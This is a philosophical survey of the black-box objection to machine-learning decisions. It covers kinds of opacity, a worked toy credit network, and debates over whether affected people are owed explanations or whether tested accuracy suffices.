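# The black-box objection to machine learning: what it requires of explanation and transparency, and whether looking inside models meets it

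## What the black-box objection says

The black-box objection is that using a machine-learning model for important decisions is wrong, or at least suspect, because nobody can understand how the model works. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot. For example, when a bank uses such a model to refuse a loan, it knows what data it entered about the applicant, but neither the bank nor the applicant can say how that data led to the refusal. Critics have raised the objection against credit scores, no-fly lists, software that diagnoses disease, and the risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing.

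Scientists have a related worry about algorithms, even when there is no applicant who could be wronged. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. The philosopher Kathleen Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that some of these physicists called it "a nightmare" to let an algorithm choose which collisions to keep if nobody could reconstruct its choices.

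In this report, the decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the loan applicant. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model (the bank), and the developer is whoever built it, often a different company.

### How a model gets its rule

In older software, a programmer writes the rule. If a bank wants to refuse everyone whose debts exceed half their income, the programmer puts that rule in the code, where anyone who reads the code can find it. In machine learning, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions, and the predictions themselves result from that learning (Beisbart and Räz 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*).

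The usual method is supervised learning, which Räz (2024) describes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. The developer collects past cases, each of which pairs input variables (facts such as income) with a known outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. She picks a type of model, which is essentially a long formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the formula's predictions are from the recorded outcomes, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Finally, she tests the model on cases she held back, to see whether it does well on people whose cases were not used in training. She never writes down who should get a loan. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research on the internal parts of neural networks, likewise describes the abilities of today's AI systems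 as learned, with developers needing to design only the training process.

Deep neural networks attract the objection most. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and a deep one has many layers. Each unit adds up numbers from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer.

A toy credit model, small enough to work by hand, shows the sort of thing that comes out of training. Imagine that a bank has trained a network with three input variables: income *i* and existing debt *d*, both in thousands of euros, and *a*, the number of years the applicant has lived at the same address. The network has two internal units and one output (the "max" means that a negative result counts as zero):

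- h1 = max(0, i − 2d − 10)
- h2 = max(0, 5 − a)
- score = h1 − 4·h2

The bank approves a loan when the score is at least 8. Suppose an applicant earns 30, owes 4 and has been at her address for 3 years. Her h1 is 30 − 8 − 10 = 12 and her h2 is 5 − 3 = 2. Her score is therefore 12 − 4·2 = 4, so the bank refuses her.

Nobody at this bank typed in a penalty for people who have moved lately. But anyone who looks at h2 for a minute can see one there. The unit is above zero only for people with less than five years at their address, so "recently moved" is a fair name for what it stands for. A pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something in this way is an internal feature. With a little algebra the whole rule comes out in one sentence: the bank approves if income minus twice the debt reaches 18, plus another 4 for every year short of five at the address. (The applicant has 22 and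 needs 26.)

A little algebra is not enough to explain a working network, which may have thousands or many millions of units, few of them with an obvious name. Creel points out that someone with all the weights could still trace a new image through every layer and predict its label, at least for a smaller network. Yet this person would not know why the network had classified the image correctly, how much each unit had contributed, or why another network sorts images differently. Beisbart and Räz say this is because so many units affect one another that scientists cannot easily match any unit's activity to something they recognise in the data. So the developer can have every parameter and still be unable to say why the model treats recent movers as it does, or whether it picks them out at all.

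### Opacity and its neighbours

A system is opaque to someone who does not or cannot know or understand how it works. People complain of opacity in different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another. In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) describes with examples.

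Sometimes a system is opaque because its owner keeps the details secret. Google does not publish the details of its search ranking, partly because competitors would copy them and website owners would game them. Governments have similar motives for hiding how they identify likely tax fraud. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, it can be undone. Legislators could change the secrecy laws or appoint auditors to inspect the systems on the public's behalf.

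Opacity can also come from a lack of expertise. If a bank published its source code, most of its customers could not read it. Better schooling would help, and so would journalists who can explain the code.

Neither remedy removes Burrell's remaining form of opacity, which comes from a mismatch between how people reason and how a learning algorithm handles its data, by mathematical optimisation over perhaps tens of thousands of properties at once. Even an expert with full access faces this mismatch, so the black-box objection is more than a complaint about corporate secrecy. It also shows why transparency, in the sense of the availability of information about a system, differs from understanding. A developer who publishes every weight is fully transparent about the weights, but the mismatch remains.

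Complexity is harder to set aside, because it contributes to opacity. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes opacity both to the systems' high complexity and to the fact that people train them instead of programming them. Yet complexity on its own is an old problem. Scientists extend climate models by adding components such as sea ice or vegetation, along with patches ("kludges") that make the model run but have no principled basis. Creel treats the resulting obscurity as an accident of size, since a smaller program of the same type would be easier to follow, and a good map of its parts would help. But in a deep network, the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous, and a map of them shows almost nothing. Most of what people find forbidding about these networks may even be irrelevant to their opacity. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*,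 considers five of their common properties and two kinds of opacity, and argues that each kind stems from just one of the five.

Philosophers most often start from a definition that predates the deep-learning boom. Paul Humphreys proposed it in 2009, when writing about computer simulations in physics and biology. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know at *t* some element of the process that is relevant to knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not possibly come to know all such elements. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) highlights two features of this definition. Opacity is a lack of knowledge, so it is not a property of the machine alone. It is also relative to an agent, so the toy model is opaque to the refused applicant, who has seen none of it, but not to the developer.

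Humphreys also tied opacity to speed, because computers run through their steps faster than anyone can follow. A June 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber keeps speed in its definition of "Humphreys opacity", which is an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person responsible. The post says neither users nor engineers can do this for today's large language models. Creel thinks speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone can check it afterwards in the log. Slowing a big program down would not help much, because reading the steps could take longer than a human life, and a reader who finished might still not see how they work together. She seems right about explanation, though a doctor who has to act within the minute may reasonably care about speed as well.

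Creel proposes asking which level of a system is obscure. She describes three forms of "transparency", by which she means knowledge that a skilled person can actually have, and this requires more than available information.

*Functional* transparency is knowledge of the overall algorithm, the high-level rule that takes inputs to outputs. For the toy model, that rule is 18 plus 4 for each missing year. A machine-learning system involves two algorithms that are easy to confuse, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. People who say "we know the algorithm" often mean the first.

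*Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Two programs can implement the same algorithm with different code, and either can contain errors that go unnoticed. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

*Run* transparency is knowledge of one particular run of a program, including the hardware and the data. Creel gives two examples of faults that can't be found by reading the program. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope. Risk scores for defendants often rely on prior arrests, and where police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct, the data introduce a bias that doesn't appear in the code. In the toy case, suppose the applicant has lived at her address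 for six years but the bank's file is out of date. The bank would then refuse her by mistake, even though nothing is wrong with the rule or the code.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Deep networks mainly lack the functional kind. Their developers can follow the steps but do not know what overall rule those steps implement.

### Is the black box a myth?

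Some critics deny that anything is missing. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, accuse those who call neural networks black boxes of "mysterianism", which is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, applied here to machines that people built. They write that engineers know the structure of these networks, what the networks are for and what mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. All computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", sometimes behave in ways that nobody can predict, but experts still understand them. On this view, talk of mystery mostly helps to sell AI. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes a related charge. He grants that the inner connections of a network are obscure, but says that the early campaigners against black boxes were asking about other things, such as the data that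 banks were using to automate loan decisions. He argues that a company makes a policy decision when it withholds its training data or its hidden instructions to a chatbot, and that the mathematics does not excuse this.

The blogger kripken (2026) replied to Guest and colleagues with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose work Creel also draws on. A system can be described by its goal, by its algorithm, or by its physical or mathematical make-up, and for neural networks people lack a description of the algorithm. For example, someone trying to beat a traditional chess program gets no help from knowing that it plays chess and having the computer it runs on, but knowing that it looks only three moves ahead helps a great deal, because they can then prepare a threat that takes four.

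Guest and colleagues also ask why we should fail to understand thousands of units if we understand one. kripken answers that a large enough network can compute things that no single unit can. Even the toy model does this, because it counts years at the address only up to five, and no single weighted sum with a cut-off can do that.

On the narrow question, kripken has the stronger argument. A bank could know everything that Guest and colleagues list and still be unable to tell a customer whether its model scores people lower for moving house. But Salvaggio is right that companies have simply not disclosed much of what they describe as unknowable, and this affects how the objection should be stated.

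### The argument and its four blanks

Set out in steps, the black-box objection runs like this:

1. Deployers use machine-learning models to make, or largely to settle, important decisions about people.
2. Using a model in this way is acceptable only if someone can explain its workings.
3. For many of these models, deep neural networks above all, nobody can explain the workings.
4. So using those models in this way is unacceptable.

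Anyone who finds that too strong can weaken the second premise, so that a lack of explanation is a reason against using a model but doesn't rule it out. The conclusion is then only that the use is suspect.

Few people dispute the first premise. The third is a claim about the state of research, and work on the internal mechanisms of networks may one day make it false. The objection's moral force depends on the second premise, which is incomplete because "explain its workings" leaves open who should get the explanation, what it should explain, what kind of explanation it should be, and how the recipient will use it.

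Decision subjects have the most obvious claim to an explanation, but loan officers, developers, regulators and courts have claims too. Humphreys' definition already makes opacity relative to a person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* adds that different elements of a system are relevant to different people, so several explanations of one system can be equally legitimate without being equally useful to a given person. Facchini and Termine say that the meaning of opacity also depends on the context and the users' purposes. They complain that most researchers skip the question of what opacity means and just compare a system with a linear regression or a set of written rules, assuming that those are transparent.

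People may want different things explained. The applicant may want to understand the decision in her own case, or the bank's general policy, which includes choices made outside the network, such as setting the pass mark at 8 and collecting address history. Or someone may want to understand the model's internal parts and how they work together. Explaining one of these often doesn't explain the others. Creel gives the extreme case of a program in which the only path anyone can follow leads straight to an error message. Being able to follow that path isn't enough to understand the program.

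Räz thinks decision subjects may still have a use for a model's insides, because what a person wants explained is different from what goes into explaining it. The applicant isn't curious about h2, but the best explanation of her refusal may well have to mention h2.

An explanation here is an answer to a why-question that lets a given person understand a decision or a model. The same why-question can be a request for different things. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want the cause, which is that h2 took 8 points off her 12. She may want the rule that the bank applies to everyone. Or she may want a justification, meaning a reason that makes the refusal right or acceptable. In that case the 8 points are not enough, because she will also want to know why moving house should count against anybody. Beisbart and Räz suggest that people who claim a right to an explanation arguably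 want a justification, but they add that nobody can give the reasons for a decision without explaining it to some extent.

A question can also include a contrast. Räz shows how the applicant might narrow her question from "why this result?" to "why refusal instead of approval?", and then to "which facts close to mine would have led to approval?" Each narrower question excludes some information that was relevant to the one before. He does not think every explanation needs a contrast. For a model as simple as the toy one, the broad question has a complete answer.

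People want explanations for different uses. A rejected loan applicant might want to contest the decision or to adapt so that she succeeds next time. A loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the score, and a regulator audits it for discrimination or error. Citizens may ask whether a bank or a state can legitimately use such a method to exercise power over people. Philosophical Disquisitions distinguishes worries about what a system produces from worries about how it produces it. Reliance and most auditing concern results, but legitimacy concerns procedure, so a model with excellent results could still be illegitimate. Creel reports that doctors often don't use diagnostic software because it gives no reasons for its output, even when studies show that it reduces error.

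With the blanks filled in, the same toy model faces very different demands:

| Who asks | About what | Kind of answer | Use | What the toy model offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her refusal | Cause | Contesting | The file says three years at the address, which cost her 8 points. Is the file right? |
| The applicant | Her refusal | Cause, with a contrast | Adapting | With four years at the address she would have scored 8 and got the loan. |
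| A loan officer | The model | Rule | Relying | Savings are not an input, so the score is a poor guide to a pensioner who lives on them. |
| A regulator | The policy | Rule | Auditing | Above the minimum income, each year short of five costs as much as 4,000 euros of income. |
| A citizen | The policy | Reason | Legitimating | Nothing. The bank has to say why people who move should pay for it. |

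Everyone can see everything inside the toy model in the last row, but a demand for reasons still goes unanswered. So full transparency would not meet some of the demands people make when they raise the black-box objection.

The argument works only if the second and third premises refer to the same kind of explanation. Plausibly, a bank owes an applicant the cause of her refusal so that she can contest it. It is also plausible that nobody can give an engineer a full account of how a large network works. But the bank might be able to tell the applicant what she needs without that full account, so the two claims together don't show that it can't meet its obligation. A fair amount of writing on the subject conflates the two kinds of explanation.

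### Does "interpretability" mean anything?

Computer scientists call the property that black boxes lack "interpretability" or "explainability". The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that these words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Her complaint goes beyond tidiness. If nobody has an adequate account of what interpretability is, then nobody can tell whether a given technical property, such as having few parameters, amounts to it, and researchers cannot know when they have solved the problem. She recommends that people talk directly about the ends they have in view, such as justification or non-discrimination. (She also argues that responsible users can often reach those ends without interpreting anything, which is a separate claim.)

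There is little agreement on what the key terms in this debate mean. Beisbart and Räz collect conflicting definitions. One requires that people be able to understand a system's operations, and another that they be able to extract knowledge from it about relationships in the data. They also discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues on which the outputs of neural networks are already explainable. On this proposal, a full list of a network's activations explains any output because it gives the causes, even though the list is too complicated for anyone to follow. If that counts as an explanation, the third premise of the objection is false for every neural network. Beisbart and Räz find this usage stipulative. Fleisher also sees little agreement about the terms, and judging by the title of their 2025 paper, *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, Raleigh and Knoks thought that "opacity"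 still needed clarifying.

Filling in the blanks answers the complaint by making a general definition of interpretability unnecessary. The applicant's test is whether, having heard that her file says three years, she can find out that it is wrong and get it corrected. The regulator's test is whether the stated rule predicts what the bank does to applicants the regulator picks. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. This concedes a good deal to Krishnan, since we now judge explanations mainly by the ends they serve. But the demand for explanation was not empty, because a person contesting a decision needs an answer about that decision, and it is possible to tell whether she has got one.

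Beisbart and Räz suggest that understanding a model may be valuable in itself. Even if it isn't, they suggest, it may be like money, useful for so many purposes that it makes sense to pursue it before deciding what to use it for. That seems a good reason to fund research. It is a much weaker reason to tell a particular bank to stop using a particular model, because a critic who says that has to be able to name what the bank's customers are missing.

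## The case that affected people are owed an explanation

According to the best-known account of the problem, Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), people who are given no explanation for a decision about them lack the means to stand up for their own interests. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who were fired could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

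### From self-advocacy to a right

An explanation would have been useful to these teachers. To show that they had a right to one, Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. It must also impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject, including the decision-makers who would bear it.

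The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to put one's interests and values to those who make the rules. *Agency* is the ability to plan one's conduct around the rules to achieve one's goals. *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Agency partly depends on accountability, since there is little point in spending years on a good credit record if a clerical error can undo it and nobody will correct the error.

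Many people make decisions that affect us without owing us an explanation, so Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread across departments. Those at the bottom may be harmed by an abuse of power or a misunderstanding and be unable to tell which. This might be acceptable if they could leave, but nobody can opt out of the criminal courts, and few people can do without credit. She argues that self-advocacy is therefore a condition of legitimacy and fairness in such institutions. A state may punish people only if they had a chance to obey the law, and a competition is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what it takes to win.

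She then derives the explanations people need from the three abilities. They need causal explanations for agency, which state the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. They need normative explanations for representation and accountability, which state the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. American agencies already publish their reasons when they invite comments on a proposed regulation. If the Federal Communications Commission had only asked people in 2017 whether internet providers should treat all data equally, without giving its reasons, many would not have known where to start.

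Both kinds of explanation are mostly about the rule. The bank with the toy credit model refused an applicant because its file showed only three years at her address. Vredenburgh would ask the bank to state its rule, what generally makes borrowers more likely to repay, and why moving house should count. She would not ask it to describe how the unit h2 took 8 points off the applicant's score. The facts about repayment matter because rules often rely on proxies. An applicant who knows only the rule can wait a year and get the loan, but if frequent moves were just a sign of unsteady income, she will be no more likely to repay it.

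Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the reasons for a decision matter too, and that telling people only what to do to change it can even be a kind of control. Child-protection agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk to children at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving to a new home. This would give parents some power over the outcome, but it would also increase the state's power over them, because they could hardly refuse the advice and would have no way to question whether it made sense.

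Evidence that something has gone wrong may not be enough for people who aren't experts, because they often can't see what is wrong with using a particular fact until they hear why the decision-maker thought it relevant. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All required personality tests, and he got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and on that evidence his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks that most applicants like Kyle whose fathers are not lawyers would never have complained.

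The remaining problem is cost. Simple explanations may be too crude to help anyone, detailed ones are too hard for most people to use, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive for deployers. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them with it. Claimants lacked such help when Indiana automated its welfare applications. They got notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Even a high-level description can help people challenge decisions. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that claimants earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners made this public, people with seasonal work could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing how the system had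 processed their own cases.

For a deep network, however, a simple description of the rule may be false. Developers can train a simpler model to imitate the network and publish that model's rule, but the two models may produce different results for some applicants. Vredenburgh accepts that people could be left with an illusion of understanding, and her response depends on the stakes. On her view, people have no right to an explanation when little is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes important entitlements, it must not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes important benefits, rougher explanations are enough, provided that the competitors are equally well placed. Her argument therefore supports the black-box objection's conclusion for only some of the uses that critics have in mind.

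### What the powerful owe to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Algorithms concentrate this power. For example, COMPAS is a secret algorithm that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States. The head of the company that owns it could affect those decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

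Lazar holds that people who exercise power, even for good ends, must follow proper procedures, which he calls legitimacy, and must have the right to exercise it, which he calls authority. That right comes from the authorisation of the people subject to the power. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that both conditions hold. Nobody can find this out if officials cannot explain how they decide.

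An earlier version of the paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives several arguments for publicity. The simplest is that people cannot hold officials to a procedure unless they can tell whether the officials follow it. Lazar also makes the bolder claim that if you cannot tell whether those in power are treating you as an equal, then they are not. He compares authorisation to consent, and consent is doubtful when people do not know what they are consenting to. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The computer may have picked this person, but nobody can prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

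The litter case shows less than he needs. A badge would establish the constable's authority without anyone having to understand how the computer chose. So the example supports a demand for records of who authorised what, but the demand to know how a system reaches its decisions has to rest on the other arguments. The argument about procedures seems sufficient, because if a visa office must treat like cases alike, somebody has to be able to check whether it does.

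Lazar and Vredenburgh disagree about who should get the explanation. Lazar thinks deployers owe it to decision subjects but mainly to the political community, so they don't have to explain every decision as they make it. They have to be able to explain their system when the public asks, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. If applicants could exploit a rule once they knew it, the government can explain it privately to elected representatives. This solution doesn't help a defender of self-advocacy much, because the applicant needs the information herself.

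Lazar's argument also gives bank customers a weaker claim to an explanation. In the final version he applies the publicity requirement specifically to governing power, the power to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. Government agencies have this power, and so do social media companies when they police speech. In the earlier version he says that companies with ordinary market power operate with the public's permission and may not have to meet the full procedural standards. A bank that refuses a loan is therefore a doubtful case for Lazar, but one of the clearest for Vredenburgh, who observes that American law treats credit as something like an entitlement.

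Pamuk objects that a system can satisfy Lazar's procedural standards and still be unacceptable. When the pandemic cancelled British school examinations in 2020, the government assigned grades with an algorithm that did not use machine learning. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, good students at large state schools suffered most, and two senior officials resigned. Yet the education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Pamuk argues that the public could challenge it because people learned about the aims behind it, such as limiting grade inflation, and saw which schools those aims disadvantaged.

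Lazar could accept most of this, since he too says that designers bury value judgements in their systems and that citizens must be able to see and reject those judgements. But the case shows that an explanation should cover the system's aims and its effects on different groups, even when the system's procedures are sound.

### Does it matter that a machine decided?

Jongepier and Keymolen argue in *Explanation and agency* (2022) that when people deserve an explanation, the reason is not that a machine made the decision. A patient also deserves one when an overworked doctor phones to tell him that he has heart problems and needs surgery, and explains nothing further. Machines pick our songs and driving routes, and hardly anyone minds. There are also always people behind an automated decision, who chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to use the system.

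On their view, the doctor fails to respect the patient's deliberative agency, which is the ability to form judgements and to make and carry out plans for reasons of one's own. A patient who doesn't know why he needs surgery is in no position to agree to it, refuse it or ask for a second opinion. They compare withholding the explanation to lying. In an example from Kant, a borrower falsely promises to repay, so the lender ends up giving away money that he had agreed only to lend. The comparison is loose, because the lender has a false belief, while the patient knows that he is missing something. But both have to act without relevant information that someone else could have given them.

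They say the right applies only if the missing knowledge matters to the person's central plans and some other person or institution is responsible for providing it. The explanation goes to the affected person and consists of reasons. For instance, a clinician should say why she recommends the operation and why she relied on the software in this case, but she need not describe the network.

This account explains the patient's complaint better than one based on institutional rules does. But it is very broad. It even includes a right to know why a friend is late, and whether or not we have such a right, a regulator could not enforce it. Vredenburgh's restriction to institutions that people cannot leave better explains why a bank should have a duty it can't decline.

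### What an explanation has to be

All these accounts need a standard for what counts as explaining a decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, begins with difference makers, which are factors without which the decision would have gone differently. If a bank refuses you a mortgage because you lack a long loan history, the lack of history is a difference maker, and knowing about it may be all you need to improve your next application.

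But if you want to know whether the bank is being fair, you will also ask why loan history counts. It may be good evidence of responsible borrowing, or it may just correlate with being well off, in which case the rule would tend to entrench existing inequality. In a similar example from Taylor, YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles what you have watched before. The recommendation is more worrying if the system favours such videos because people who like them watch for longer. Similarity explains the recommendation either way, so citing it doesn't tell you whether the system favours them for that reason. Taylor concludes that for some purposes people need a *reason explanation*, which gives the motivation behind an action.

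She then raises three problems. Developers may be unable to find the difference makers in a complex model. There may be no reasons behind a model's output, and asking for them may be like asking a tree why it dropped a branch on your car. And a right that covered everything people might want to know would force banks, schools, hospitals and police forces to disclose far more than actuaries and bank managers did. She suggests judging automated decisions by their outcomes, but leaves open how well this would protect an individual's autonomy.

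A partial answer to the problem about reasons is that the relevant reasons are the deployer's. Taylor replies that companies keep their reasons secret as well, but a right to explanation is meant to end that secrecy, so the secrecy can hardly be an argument against the right. A harder difficulty is that the bank may have no reason for penalising recent movers except that doing so helps the model predict repayment. That is a reason of a sort, but somebody would have to study the borrowers to learn whether a recent move predicts repayment only because poorer people move more often. Examining h2 would not settle it. Vredenburgh seems to accept this, since she says that producing causal explanations means doing social science.

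Checking outcomes is also a poor substitute for an explanation in some cases. An audit of thousands of loans might find the bank's decisions accurate and fair overall, but that would not help an applicant whose file contained the wrong address history.

### Is the right superfluous?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three possible rights: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation based on public reason (roughly, the idea that a state must justify its power in terms its citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what its defenders want than some alternative.

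The toy bank shows why someone might think a right to an explanation of individual decisions is unnecessary. If the file is wrong, the applicant needs to see it, correct it and appeal, and arguably she can do all this without an explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, describing an applicant who is told that her credit history was too short and her debts too high, but who still cannot show that the decision was mistaken.

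A rejected loan applicant whose file has 400 entries could check them all and still not know which mistakes had mattered. If the bank tells her that her address history cost her the loan, she knows where to look. But a true explanation may not help her find the mistake. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with 4,000 euros more income, and she would never suspect the address. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly conclude that such statements, called counterfactual explanations, are an inefficient way to find errors in data.

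Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right. Rarity alone does not rule out a right, though. Defendants have a right to a lawyer even though many would get the same verdict without one, because nobody can tell beforehand whose verdict a lawyer would change. The same reasoning supports a right to an explanation for people refused loans, if explanations take little work to produce. If each one takes an expert a week, Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is much more convincing.

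They also complain that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in social and natural science. That is a fair criticism of anyone who singles out machines, and perhaps of the European Union's AI Act, whose right to an explanation applies to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It doesn't apply to Vredenburgh or to Jongepier and Keymolen, who would hold human deciders to the same standard. Vredenburgh also points to duties that institutions already have, such as American lenders' duty to give the principal reasons for turning someone down. But applying the same standard to humans and machines makes the right very broad, which makes Taylor's worry about the burden more serious.

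For whole systems, some critics would ask deployers for something other than an explanation. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, want algorithms to help people understand why a decision is correct. Lazar replies to such proposals that showing a decision is correct does not show how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. He could welcome independent auditors checking these things for the public, but the auditors would then need the explanation.

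### The price in accuracy

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy and ask whether it can support a general right to an explanation. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (somebody else can check it). They argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decision environments, where nobody can set the criteria for a good decision in advance and decision-makers have to discover them.

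An editor who chooses novels for a publisher may recognise a good manuscript partly by a feel that she cannot put into words. If she has to give every rejected author true and checkable reasons, she can invent reasons afterwards, which would be unreliable. Or she can choose by things an outsider can check, such as the sales of the author's last book, and publish worse novels. Cordasco and Véliz think there is a structurally similar trade-off in AI systems. A deployer who allows a network to use only criteria that people can state and check may lose whatever else the network had learned. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to thick explanations, because requiring them would systematically make decisions worse. Organisations may still owe such explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

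Vredenburgh suggests that institutions decide with a complex model and explain with a simpler rule, but this does not escape the argument, because the explanation is unreliable wherever the rule and the model disagree. A better reply is that, on her account, a right may impose a burden as long as nobody could reasonably reject that burden, and showing that accuracy must suffer does not show by how much. Another is that many of the institutions she worries about should not be discovering their criteria as they go. Legislators decide what counts as a crime and who qualifies for welfare, and people who could not learn those criteria would have a complaint however accurate the decisions were.

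The objection is strongest for decisions such as hiring and promotion. Vredenburgh says only that she is neutral on how far the requirements extend in the labour market. Lending falls in between, because the bank knows it wants its money back but has to find out who is likely to repay. So Cordasco and Véliz seem right that self-advocacy doesn't support a general right to thick explanations. It still supports a narrower right against institutions that ought to fix their rules in advance.

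### What the explanation would have to contain

An explanation serves self-advocacy only if the decision subject receives it in words that she or a free adviser can use. It should state the rule the deployer actually applies, the main reasons for that rule, and what generally helps people satisfy it. The wrong-address example suggests that it should also state which facts about her the decision depended on, although Vredenburgh asks for less detail about individual cases.

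The toy bank could fit this in a letter that states its one-sentence rule about income, debt and years at the address. The letter would say that the applicant fell 4,000 euros short because the bank's file shows three years at her address, and explain why the bank thinks house moves are relevant to repayment. It should also tell her how to appeal because, as Vredenburgh notes, an explanation can't get a decision overturned without an appeals process.

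An explanation serves legitimacy only if it lets competent citizens, or people acting for them, judge the whole system. A visa office, for example, would have to state the rules it applies and who turned the law into those rules. It would also have to say what data the developer trained the model on and whether such data are proper evidence about an applicant. Lazar also wants to know whether the office treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data, or a different model that was just as accurate, would have reversed its decisions. If Pamuk is right, the office should also state its aims, how it weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals, and which groups lose out. There must also be a record of who made these choices and on whose authority.

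The office could find much of this in its contracts, minutes and test results. But both kinds of explanation have to state the rule the deployer actually applies. If part of that rule is inside a deep network, the deployer first needs a way to find out what that part is.

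## The case that tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers reject the second premise of the black-box objection. They think a model is acceptable for important decisions if there is good evidence that it gets them right, and that proper testing can provide this evidence without the deployer having to know what rule the model follows.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued for this view in 2019, using medicine as his main example. We expect experts to explain their recommendations, and in some fields they can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain design because her field has a fairly complete account of the causes involved. Medicine has no such account, and doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though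 its mechanism is still uncertain.

London adds that doctors have sometimes harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies partly on associations that her colleagues can't inspect. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge.

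He sets a high standard for testing. Regulators would approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several data sets, look for situations in which it fails, and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Audits would continue after the trials.

London discusses a case that shows why the named task matters. Researchers found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use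 it to decide who needs care most without testing it for that task.

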